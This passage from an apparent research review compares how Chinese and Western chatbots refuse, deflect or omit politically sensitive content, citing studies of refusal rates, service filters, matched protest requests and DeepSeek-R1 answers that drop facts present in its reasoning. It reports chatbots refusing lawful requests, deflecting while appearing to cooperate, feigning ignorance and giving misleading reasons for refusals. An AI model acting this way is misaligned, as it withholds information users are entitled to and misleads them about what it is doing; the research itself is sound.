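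Refusals also looked different to users. Qwen displayed a content security warning. Doubao's refusal looked like an ordinary reply, although a pop-up suggested changing the subject. DeepSeek gave no warning when it blocked a question, so a user could not tell the block from a refusal written by the model.

The researchers also recorded 57 refusals that the models had written themselves, 36 of them from DeepSeek. The questions that led to these refusals did so in only about three of five attempts on average, but each model used exactly the same few sentences every time. This is a problem for the method of Noels and colleagues, who take repeated wording as a sign of a filter, because a trained model can evidently repeat itself word for word too. Asking the same question several times is a better test. A refusal on every attempt suggests a filter on the question, while an occasional refusal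 suggests that it came from either the model or a filter on the answer.

Ablove and colleagues argue that companies add filters because training is too unreliable to satisfy a strict legal requirement. The refusals written by the models are inconsistent, which supports this argument. The team repeated the tests outside China, from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, and found the same methods of blocking. The question filters were just as consistent there. The counts describe early 2025, and all five services have changed since then.

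### Pan and Xu's comparison of nine models

A count of blocked questions does not show whether Chinese models refuse more than others. Pan and Xu tested this by putting 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They drew the questions from three sources:

- events that earlier research had found the government censoring on social media
- events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022
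- Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015

The researchers held 100 conversations with each model, except Baidu's Ernie Bot, for which they obtained fewer. In each conversation, they asked all the questions in random order. They counted a response as a refusal if it was under about 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This rule agreed with human and model judgements more than 90% of the time, but it can miss a long, polite refusal or count an honest "I do not know" as a refusal.

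In Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The rates for the American models ranged from zero, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, to 2.8%, for a version of Meta's Llama 2 that others had modified to remove its restrictions. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers. BaiChuan's averaged 172 characters, the shortest average of the nine models. Refusals are short, but the Chinese models' answers were still shorter on average after the researchers removed every refusal, so refusal rates don't capture the whole difference between the two groups.

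All the models the researchers could test in both Chinese and English refused less in English, but the change within each model was much smaller than the gap between the Chinese and American models. Chinese training text is one possible reason, unrelated to regulation, that Chinese models refuse more, since years of censorship had already removed material from it. The results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, because the same models should then refuse far less in English.

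Another possibility is that Chinese companies have different customers or fewer resources, and so build models that are generally more cautious or less capable. That should affect answers to less sensitive questions too. The researchers therefore looked separately at the 30 less sensitive questions among the 145, on subjects such as regulations and historical events that people in China can discuss publicly. They confirmed that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on each. On these questions the gap in refusals was much smaller, and the two groups' answers were similar in length.

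The ChatGLM version in the study came out before China's rules for chatbots took effect, and it refused far less often than the Chinese models released afterwards. The rules may explain this difference, but ChatGLM's origin as a university project may explain it just as well.

Pan and Xu are cautious about causes because they observed existing models and could not vary the rules that companies faced. Their checks suggest that training text, market demand and technical limits cannot explain the whole gap, but any of these could explain part of it. A stronger test would compare similar Chinese models that the regulations did and did not cover, or the same models before and after the rules changed, and one ChatGLM version is not enough for that. The study also queried the models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which other software uses to connect to them, so people using the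 companies' websites and apps may have seen different rates.

### Rates in newer models

Seven of the nine models in that study date from 2023, so its rates are weak evidence about current ones. The most recent comparable figures come from *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models would write social media posts for state propaganda campaigns. As a control, it also asked for posts based on 50 uncontroversial political facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-documented claims critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen protests. It phrased each request in four ways, always in English. The table shows how often some of the models wrote the post with the claim intact.

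| Model | Developer | Uncontroversial facts | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 70% | 83% |

Three of the four Chinese models wrote far fewer posts when the facts were critical of China. The number written by the fourth, GLM 5.2, barely changed, so a model's country of origin does not reliably predict what it will refuse. OpenAI's model also wrote fewer posts, but the drop was much smaller. Moonshot's filter rejected 55 of the 200 requests critical of China that were sent to Kimi K3. These rejections account for a little over a third of the cases in which the post was not written as asked. In the rest,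 Kimi K3 itself refused or wrote a weakened post.

A post that softened the claim also counted against the model, so these figures are not strict refusal rates. Writing a post is also a different task from answering a question. For both reasons, we cannot tell from these results whether DeepSeek refuses more or less than the 36% that Pan and Xu found. The results do show that large differences in how models treat Chinese political subjects persisted into mid-2026.

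Refusals are rare in ordinary use. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested 20 models on almost 3,000 questions about companies' annual reports. The eight Chinese models refused 18 of 23,736 requests, or 0.08%, and the other 12 refused none. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five financial questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company, apparently because its annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. GLM 5 refused a question about Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions business disruption from the Hong Kong protests. The measured refusal rate therefore depends heavily on which questions the researcher chooses.

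### Lawful requests that Western models refuse

Western models also refuse some lawful requests, usually because of company policy. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, measured this with 64 requests on contested subjects, including reparations for slavery, transgender athletes and whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. Of these, 24 asked for the arguments behind a position and 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting one. They sent each request once, in English, to eight models in August and September 2025. They counted a reply that contradicted the request as a refusal, but not a reply that fulfilled the request and added counterarguments.

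| Model | Gave the arguments | Wrote the Facebook post | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral) | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% |

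GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have the same overall score but refused different kinds of requests. All the Western models explained every position and refused only some requests to write a post advocating one, so a user could still learn the arguments. The two Chinese models sometimes refused to explain the arguments at all, which withheld information from the user. These refusals were always on subjects sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen and the treatment of Uyghurs.

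Western models accepted more requests in 2025 than in the think tank's first test in February 2024. The share accepted rose from 36% to 73% for Anthropic, from 46% to 91% for Google and from 71% to 80% for OpenAI. In 2024 Anthropic's model wrote none of the Facebook posts. The 2025 test used a larger set of requests, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Some of this caution remains in newer models. In the tests by Quelle and colleagues, Anthropic's models wrote about 70% of the posts on uncontroversial facts, compared with 94% to 97% for OpenAI's. Refusals explain only part of the shortfall. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, added unrequested advice about journalism ethics, which the judge model counted as weakening the claim. Claude Opus 5 wrote more posts critical of China than uncontroversial ones, so its caution does not appear to protect any particular government.

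### Restrictions in the weights and in the service

Liu and colleagues observe that every copy of a model keeps the restrictions in its weights, while a filter applies to only one service. A model uses its weights to calculate how likely each possible next word is, and training it to refuse adjusts them so that, after certain requests, the response is likely to begin with an apology. A filter is a separate program, so a copy of the weights does not include it.

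Spörer found a clear example of refusals caused by a filter. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 of the financial questions as "high risk" when Spörer sent them through Moonshot's own API. Six of them concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. When Spörer sent the same questions through an intermediary that forwards requests to Moonshot's systems, the model answered all 20. Changing the route should have made little difference if the weights had caused these refusals.

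By contrast, the refusals by Alibaba's Qwen probably came from the model's weights. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accessed Qwen through Google's Vertex AI, which hosts models from many companies, rather than through Alibaba's service. Qwen still refused almost half of the requests, including questions about subjects sensitive in China. A Google filter is an unlikely explanation, because Llama 4 accepted 95% of the same requests on the same platform.

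Restrictions of this kind can spread to products whose makers never chose them. Pan and Xu mention that GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Qwen, has raised concerns about inherited censorship. A company that builds on a model can retrain it to refuse less, but it first has to notice the restriction.

An intermediary does not always remove a filter. Quelle and colleagues also used an intermediary, and Moonshot still blocked 55 of their requests. Auditors therefore need to record exactly how they reached a model. Three other Chinese models, GLM-4.7, Qwen3-Max and Ernie 5.1, refused nothing in Spörer's test. But Spörer reached all three through intermediaries, and they may refuse the same questions on their makers' own services.

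## Which political requests are refused

Two models with the same refusal rate can restrict very different things. One may be cautious about anything that sounds risky, while the other refuses only what a particular government considers dangerous. A theory of censorship can help distinguish them by predicting which requests the second model will refuse. King, Pan and Roberts found that Chinese censors deleted posts that could bring people together and left most criticism alone. A model that restricts the same things should refuse to help organise a petition more often than it refuses to help write a critical essay, even if the petition supports the government. It should also be stricter about petitions in China than about petitions elsewhere, because a crowd in another country doesn't threaten the Chinese government.

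### Testing the theory with matched requests

Liu and colleagues tested both predictions on ten models. Four were Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four were American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). The other two, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, are small models that anyone can download, and the researchers analysed them separately.

The team wrote 216 requests from the point of view of an ordinary citizen, all for lawful and nonviolent activities. They covered 18 policies, such as pension reform, election procedures and rules on online speech. Each policy had 12 versions, one for every combination of three features:

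- the place, which was China, a foreign democracy or a fictional location
- collective-action potential, which was high if the citizen wanted to organise other people and low if the citizen only wanted to express an opinion
- the citizen's stance, which was support for the government's policy or opposition to it

In one version about the minimum wage, for example, the citizen wants help organising a peaceful strike in Guangzhou and Wuhan to oppose the Chinese government's new policy. The matching versions change only the name of the government and the cities, which become Lyon and Marseille or the invented Riverton and Oakvale. In the opinion version, the citizen wants help researching and writing a brief, based on official statistics, that sets out their opposition. The remaining versions replace "opposition" with "support". Organising and opinion requests were equally long, so length cannot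 explain a difference in how models respond to them. Twelve further requests concerned activities with no political content, such as a book drive or a blood donation day, to check whether models avoid helping to organise anything.

The researchers sent each request in English in a new conversation. They counted a response as a refusal if the model openly declined or offered only a referral to official channels or an answer to a safer question. Some of these refusals would therefore be deflections under the five-form classification. Responses that gave part of the requested help did not count as refusals. Two AI reviewers coded the responses, and their labels agreed closely with those of human coders on a sample of 480.

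### The effects of place and organising

The table shows the percentage of requests that each group of models refused.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place | Organising | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

Changing a few place names to Chinese ones raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points. The models treated fictional places much like foreign countries, which shows that they were reacting to China in particular. Asked to help organise a petition in a Canadian city, Kimi supplied a detailed plan. When the cities were Chinese, it replied that citizens may express their opinions in accordance with the law, and pointed to official channels.

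The Chinese models also refused attempts to organise more often than opinions. Among requests that supported the government, they refused 23.6% of opinions and 53.7% of attempts to organise. Among requests that opposed it, they refused 41.7% and 65.7%. The increase among supportive requests is more informative, because protecting the government from criticism would not require refusing a rally in its favour. The models only partly match Chinese censors. Opposing the government raised refusals by 15 percentage points on average, but whether a post supported or opposed the government made almost no difference to whether censors deleted it.

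The four Chinese models also differ widely from one another, which the averages do not show. The last column of the next table is the refusal rate for organising minus the rate for opinions.

| Model | China | Foreign democracy | Effect of organising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 points |

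All four models refused requests set in China much more often than those set elsewhere, but DeepSeek refused requests about organising no more often than requests about opinions. Doubao refused almost everything set in China, so organising could make little difference there. The large effect of organising on Doubao's refusals must come almost entirely from requests set elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues expected organising to matter most when it was set in China, where it could threaten the government, but the results don't support this. The Chinese models together refused 86.1% of requests set in China, so the gap between organising and opinions there cannot be more than about 28 points. The overall gap was 27 points, so the gap in foreign and fictional places must average at least 27 as well. Organising therefore raised refusals about as much in Lyon or Riverton as in Guangzhou, if not more.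 However, refusals in China were so close to the maximum that the experiment could not have detected a much larger effect there.

Requests to organise something non-political, such as a book drive, raised the Chinese models' refusals by 8 points, much less than requests to organise a political activity did. But when the researchers tested this difference with a method that allows for having only four models, they got a p-value of 0.26, which means that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the two kinds of request had the same effect.

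All these figures come from requests in English. When the team repeated the experiment in Chinese, organising had nearly the same effect, but the gap between China and other countries was much smaller, partly because the models more often deflected than refused.

### Criticism that organises nobody

The Chinese models refused 42% of requests for criticism that did not try to organise people, which they would have helped with if they had copied the censors' selectivity. This figure averages over all three kinds of place, so it understates the refusal rate for requests about China. The published averages imply that the Chinese models refused at least 72% of opinion requests set in China, counting both supporters and critics, and at most 13% of those set elsewhere. By comparison, censors in 2011 deleted about 10% of posts on three sensitive policy subjects.

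The researchers tested whether the models refused opinion requests because they mistook them for attempts to organise. They gave the four Chinese models the same requests in Chinese and asked them to classify each one instead of helping with it. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled opinion requests as organising nobody 95.2% of the time, and they made almost no mistakes on the organising requests. Yet they had refused 20.6% of the requests they labelled as organising nobody (35% for DeepSeek, 18% for Qwen and 8% for Kimi). This comparison mixes languages, since the labels come from the Chinese test and the refusals from the English one.

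Doubao, by contrast, refused to classify 62 of the 432 political items, and 61 of those refusals concerned organising in China. The refusals don't show whether Doubao would have classified the items correctly.

In Liu and colleagues' terms, the target of control is still recognisable, since the models refuse more often when a request involves either China or organising. Enforcement is much broader than it was on social media. At least three of the models can make the distinction that the censors made, but their refusals do not follow it.

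### What the comparison with American models shows

A test on a separate set of requests found only weak evidence that Chinese models are more political than American models in what they refuse. The test paired 58 requests for help with authoritarian abuses, such as manipulating an election or censoring the press, with 58 requests for help with non-political harm of similar severity. The Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and the American models refused 64.7%, a gap of 24.1 points. On the non-political requests, the gap was only 5.7 points. The difference between these two gaps, 18.4 points, is the estimate of how much more political the Chinese models' refusals are.

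To see whether chance could produce such a figure, the team tried every way of dividing the eight models into two groups of four. About a quarter of these divisions gave a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). The estimate also depends on two permissive American models, GPT-4o and Gemini. Without them it falls to −0.9 points, because GPT-5.5 and Claude refused about as many political requests as the Chinese models did. These were requests for help with repression, which many people would want a model to refuse, so a high refusal rate here is not a sign of censorship.

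American models refused 22.9% of the matched citizen requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. Nearly all of their refusals concerned organising. The averages imply that they refused roughly 45% of organising requests set in China but almost no requests for opinions about China. This pattern is closer to what King, Pan and Roberts found than the Chinese models' behaviour is.

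China's rules for chatbots don't cover models that American companies offer elsewhere, so these models' refusals can match what a censor targets without being caused by the censor's rules. Another possible cause is that companies train models not to help people endanger themselves, and organising a protest in China can get a person arrested. The American models' refusals fit this explanation. Averaged over all three kinds of place, organising raised their refusal rate by about 22 percentage points when it opposed the government, which is riskier, and by about 7 when it supported the government. Almost all of their refusals concerned China, so both effects must be about three times as large there.

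### Flyers and poems about ten governments

American models also hesitate to criticize other repressive governments. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports how ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI responded to requests for political criticism in March 2026. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions.

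The study covered five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or do not enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place the researchers chose four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. They asked for a protest flyer criticising each target and a limerick making fun of it. They sent every request five times, in English, from an internet address in Australia, and turned off the optional filters of the cloud services they used. They counted a flyer or poem that contained no criticism as a refusal.

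The models refused 34% of these requests about restrictive places and 14% of those about permissive ones. The difference was statistically significant, but it came from only some of the models. The table covers eight of the ten models.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
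| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |

Google made both the model that refused nothing and one that refused almost only requests about restrictive places, so a company's legal position cannot fully explain the refusals.

Most models refused flyers more often than limericks. This fits the idea of collective-action potential, because a flyer can help bring people to a protest. The comparison is looser than the one in the Chinese study, since a limerick is also a joke and models may refuse satire less often.

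Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers criticising Donald Trump and all five criticising King Charles III, but none criticising Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. In some refusals it wrote that it could not criticise any political leader, even though it had produced the flyers about Trump and Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the Thai king, citing lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarch, although the request came from Australia. The Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it refused. Those reasons could still mislead users who take them as an accurate account of the company's rules.

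Taiwan has strong protections for speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Gemini 3 Pro showed the opposite mismatch for Turkey. It wrote all five flyers criticising President Erdoğan, even though Turkey enforces laws against such criticism. A model that had simply absorbed each country's speech laws should not behave in either way. Taiwan's dispute with China may have made it seem a sensitive subject, regardless of its laws.

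The study tested whether models help people criticise a government, which is different from whether they tell people the facts about it. Llama 4 Maverick refused every request for a flyer against Xi, but when the researchers asked it whether to support the Chinese Communist Party, it described human rights abuses in Xinjiang and Tibet and advised against support. A user who cannot get a flyer from a model may still be able to learn everything the flyer would contain. The same distinction applies to most of the requests by Liu and colleagues, but their opinion requests also asked for research, so refusing those did withhold some information.

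When the Oversight Board asked for opinions, such as whether a leader had done a good job, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of places. When they did answer, they were more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government than against a permissive one. Their written reasoning for that answer mentioned risk in 57% of cases for restrictive governments and 12% for permissive ones.

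The Board could not determine what caused any of these differences. It suggests that some of the weaker differences may come from associations in the training text, and that more consistent behaviour probably comes from later training. Suzor, a member of the Board, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checking by companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship.

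### An earlier case: questions about Russia

Earlier research on Russia did test access to facts. In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard political questions in Russian, Ukrainian and English. They compared answers about Vladimir Putin's government with answers about the Russian opposition and about American and Ukrainian politicians. Bard consistently refused questions about Putin in Russian, even when Google's own search engine could find the information. Its behaviour generally matched the Russian authorities' censorship guidelines, as reported in data leaked from the Russian company Yandex. Google later replaced Bard with Gemini, which restricted more political information than the company had officially confirmed.

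*LLMs as information warriors?* (2024), another study of disinformation about the war in Ukraine, also found that chatbots were especially likely to give no relevant response in Russian. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the results are not a guide to current products. They do show that an American chatbot withheld facts in a way that suited an authoritarian government. The match with the leaked guidelines is striking, but it does not establish that Google knew of or acted on them.

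Yandex's own assistant, Alice, also refuses questions. An article in the Kyiv Independent describes a test of six models on seven well-documented facts about the war, such as who started it. In this small test, Alice refused 86% of the questions in English, probably six of the seven, while most of its answers in Russian endorsed Kremlin propaganda. People outside Russia may encounter the same answers, because Russian speakers in the European Union may still use Yandex's services (Euronews, 2026).

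### Legal caution, safety training and training data

Liu and colleagues consider three explanations for why the Chinese models refuse more than the censors deleted. They observed only the models' behaviour, not how companies trained them, so they could not choose between the three.

The first explanation is legal caution about the penalties for forbidden answers. The Bell's *Russian “Trolls” turn to Western AI for their disinformation campaigns* quotes Alexander Krainov, a Yandex manager, who said that the company's chatbot refuses questions on topics where some answers could lead to criminal prosecution. Krainov added that the authorities would probably have banned the chatbot if it had answered poorly. Legal caution would explain why Chinese models refuse so many harmless opinions about China, since the Chinese rules describe forbidden content vaguely. It does not explain well why the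 American models, which are not subject to those rules, refused to help organise in China.

Safety training may be another cause. A model trained to refuse requests involving riots or violence may also become less likely to help with protests in general. This would explain the caution about organising in foreign and fictional places. It also fits the results for the two small open-weight models, where organising mattered far more than the country did. But it cannot explain why replacing Lyon with Guangzhou changes the answer so often.

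A model internally represents each request as a long list of numbers. Frank measured how these numbers shift when a request is politically sensitive in China and how they shift when it is harmful. In most of the models tested, the two shifts were almost unrelated, which suggests that political refusals are not just safety refusals applied to a new subject. In one laboratory's model, however, they were closely linked. Frank tested small models, mostly with questions about events such as Tiananmen, so the finding may not hold for larger models or for requests to organise.

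The third possible explanation is the training text. Much of what people write about protest in China describes arrests and censorship, and a model could learn from this that the subject is dangerous. Developers everywhere train on some of the same text, so this could affect American models too. The results of Yadav and colleagues weakly support this explanation. Their seven models, mostly from outside China, refused most often when a prompt concerned China or Russia and least often when it concerned the United States or France. But the paper concludes that refusals do not differ across countries, because models that refused often for one country tended to do so for all. Shared text also cannot explain why the Chinese models refused almost four times as many requests set in China as the American models did. State media and gaps left by censorship in Chinese text might add to the difference.

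American models seem willing to discuss repression in China even though they are reluctant to help someone organise there. Frank screened 46 models with sensitive questions about China and matching questions about Western countries, for example pairing the Tiananmen killings with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University. A few Chinese models treated the two sets differently, but none of the leading Western models did.

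Legal caution most plausibly explains why the Chinese models are strict about opinions, where the user faces less danger but the company still faces a penalty. For the American models, concern about the user's safety is more plausible, whether it comes from safety training or from the text itself. A researcher could test this by asking for help with a protest on the same subject outside China, such as a lawful rally at the Chinese embassy in Canberra. If models refuse this request much less often than one for a rally in Beijing, the danger to the organiser probably matters. If they refuse both equally often, the political target is a better explanation.

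## Deflection and omission

Counting refusals misses deflections and omissions, in which a model withholds information without explicitly refusing. García-Ferrero and colleagues use a judge model instead of searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" because recent Chinese models often evade political questions without using them.

### Kinds of deflection

The table shows four common ways to deflect the question "Why did people protest in Hong Kong in 2019?" The replies are constructed examples.

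| Kind | Constructed reply |
|---|---|
| Referral to an official channel | "For reliable information about this period, please visit the Hong Kong government's website." |
| Retreat into generalities | "Social issues have many causes, and people hold different views. Dialogue and stability benefit everyone." |
| Narrowing the question | "The 2019 extradition bill would have amended existing laws. In Hong Kong, a bill needs three readings before it passes." |
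| Feigned ignorance | "Hong Kong hosted many public events in 2019. Which one do you mean?" |

A chatbot may refer users to a search engine rather than a government source. When Noels and colleagues asked YandexGPT in Russian about Hunter Biden, the son of a former American president, it replied that many websites had information on the topic and linked to Yandex's search engine. A referral is a deflection if the chatbot could have answered well and didn't. Sometimes, though, a referral is the best answer. For example, someone who asks when the polls close is better off with the election office's page than with a chatbot's guess.

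Narrowing is the hardest kind to label because the reply does answer a question, though a smaller one than the user asked. If the smaller question is part of the larger one, an auditor could reasonably call the reply an omission instead.

Ignorance is feigned only if the model has the information. A model that replies only "I have no information about this" is openly declining to answer, so the reply counts as a refusal whether or not the ignorance is real. A request for clarification may also be sincere. When asked about Michael Collins, Gemini pointed out that two well-known people had that name, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut. The judge model used by Noels and colleagues recorded this sensible reply as a refusal.

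### How Western models defuse controversial questions

Western models avoid controversial questions in their own ways. In *LLMs and the generation of moderate speech*, de Keulenaar (2025) compared how eight models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5, answered 526 of the most controversial questions on Reddit. When a question scored high for risk, the models tended to refuse or to use normative language (about what is right or acceptable). When it scored high for controversy, their tone was much less consistent. In an earlier conference abstract, de Keulenaar describes the style developers train for as neutral, balanced and appreciative of complexity.

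An answer in this style teaches the user what the dispute is about if it sets out the best arguments on each side, but it is a retreat into generalities if it says only that the issue is complex and people disagree. De Keulenaar studied rhetoric rather than missing facts, so the results don't show how often each kind of answer occurs.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes OpenAI's models moving from explicit refusals towards redirection. One model declined to repeat a Wikipedia passage about the "Weinstein effect", which names people accused of sexual harassment or assault. Its reply said the allegations could be defamatory and offered a "neutral overview" instead, without explaining what was not neutral about the original. The paper calls redirection deceptive because the model appears to cooperate. That seems too harsh for this reply, which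 openly declines and gives a reason. The five-form classification would count it as a refusal. But the paper reports that OpenAI's developers regard subtler redirection as the desired approach. If so, the refusal rates of OpenAI's models could fall without users getting any more information.

### Deflection in Chinese and English

When models refuse, they usually do so openly. Of the refusals studied in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 90% were explicit and 10% implicit. How often models deflect can depend on the language of the request. When Liu and colleagues sent their matched political requests to the four Chinese models in Chinese, 23% of the answers were deflections, compared with 2% in English.

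These deflections differ slightly from those in the five-form classification. Bare referrals to official channels already counted as refusals, so the 23% were replies that gave part of the requested help, often with heavy qualifications. Some of them would be omissions in the five-form classification. The Chinese results are preliminary because they rely on two AI reviewers whose disagreements the team had not yet resolved.

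The team then recalculated its main results, counting these partial answers as failures to help. The table shows the effects, in percentage points, for the Chinese models on requests in Chinese.

| Change in the request | Refusals only | Refusals and partial answers |
|---|---|---|
| China instead of a foreign country | +18.4 | +32.3 |
| Organising instead of giving an opinion | +29.9 | +26.9 |
| Opposing the government instead of supporting it | +15.0 | +16.7 |

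The gap between China and foreign countries grew by about three quarters, because partial answers were more common when the request concerned China. The effect of organising barely changed. In English, where partial answers were rare, the gap stayed at about 62 points. Partial answers therefore explain roughly a third of the difference between the two languages (14 of 44 points), and the rest is unexplained.

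The models also hedged often about other places. If they treated fictional places like foreign ones, as they roughly did in English, these figures imply that about 32% of the Chinese-language answers about China were partial, compared with about 18% of those about other places. Much of the hedging therefore seems to be a general tendency of these models in Chinese rather than protection of the Chinese government.

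A refusal count can be misleading. Suppose an auditor sends a model 100 requests in each language. The refusal numbers below are invented, but the deflection numbers follow the rates Liu and colleagues found.

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 50 | 30 |
| Deflections | 2 | 23 |
| Non-help rate | 52% | 53% |

The non-help rate, the share of responses that withhold what the user asked for, is almost the same in English and Chinese, even though the model refuses much less often in Chinese. If the deflections contain some useful help, the non-help rate overstates the restriction. Counting each deflection as half a refusal gives 51% in English and 41.5% in Chinese, still a much smaller difference than in refusals alone.

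### Finding omissions by comparing models

Even the non-help rate doesn't count omissions, because the model still answers. Noels and colleagues looked for omissions with a five-step method that compares what different models wrote about the same political figure.

1. Each model describes the person.
2. A judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, checks the description against three lists: the United Nations' 17 development goals, the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and 14 international crimes, such as genocide and corruption.
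3. For each item, the judge decides whether the description presents the person as helping, harming, both or neither. It must use only the description, not its own knowledge. The researchers call help "praise" and harm an "accusation".
4. If at least 80% of the models that gave a valid description include the same praise or accusation, it becomes expected content.
5. A model that leaves out expected content has committed an omission.

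Suppose ten models describe a general, and nine mention war crimes. If the tenth describes only battles and medals, it has omitted an expected accusation.

In English, the models agreed on at least one crime for 310 people born in developed countries other than the United States. GPT-4o left out such a crime for 9% of them. Claude, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT tended to omit the most. Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to describe Chinese figures but often left out expected content, so counting only refusals would have made it look quite open.

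Some of these omissions may simply be due to shorter answers. Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT also wrote the least, averaging about 1,000 to 1,150 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, while the other models averaged about 1,700 to 2,900. The researchers did not adjust for length, so we can't tell how much of the omission came from avoiding accusations and how much from writing less.

The method is also weakest for the people most relevant to Chinese censorship. The models agreed on a crime for only 9 of the 57 people born in China, compared with 102 of 408 born elsewhere in Asia. When models rarely agree, it is hard to tell an omission from a disagreement. Most of the models were Western, which may make the non-Western ones appear to omit more. The groups also mix officials with dissidents, although a government would want models to omit accusations against officials and praise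 for dissidents.

Refusals can also hide omissions. DeepSeek refused to describe Liu Xiaobo, so its response could not count as an omission. A model that refuses to discuss the most sensitive people may therefore seem to give fairly complete answers about the rest.

### Comparing DeepSeek's reasoning with its answers

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before answering, so researchers can also test for omission by comparing the reasoning with the answer. If a fact appears only in the reasoning, the model didn't omit it from the answer for lack of information.

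For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles censored in China. In February and March 2025 they asked DeepSeek-R1, in Chinese, to comment on each one as a social issue in China. For comparison, they asked about 20 topics unrelated to China, including global warming, the riot at the US Capitol and internet censorship in Iran.

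The model returned an error or a blank response for only 12 of the 646 topics. For another 72, or 11%, the reasoning contained at least one of the topic's keywords but the answer contained none. The researchers describe these answers as off-topic, so they count as deflections. Most were responses to topics involving criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Topics about specific events produced more deflections than general themes did. None occurred for topics on technology or the environment, or for the 20 comparison topics.

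An ordinary summary might drop a few keywords or replace them with synonyms, but it would rarely be about a different subject. The comparison topics are a useful check because several are politically controversial outside China, but there are very few of them. Even if DeepSeek deflected on 11% of all topics, it would deflect on none of a random 20 about 9% of the time. A score of how many keywords from the reasoning also appeared in the answer provides better evidence. The sensitive topics scored significantly lower than the comparison topics, both for specific events (p = 0.001) and for general themes (p = 0.029).

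To find out what else had disappeared, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated its reply as the answer R1 should have given. They then listed words that appeared in V3's reply but not in R1's answer. These included "transparency" for 52 of the 286 answers about events and "government" for 66 of the 360 about general themes. "Oversight" appeared less often in R1's answer than in V3's for 18 event topics, and more often for only 5.

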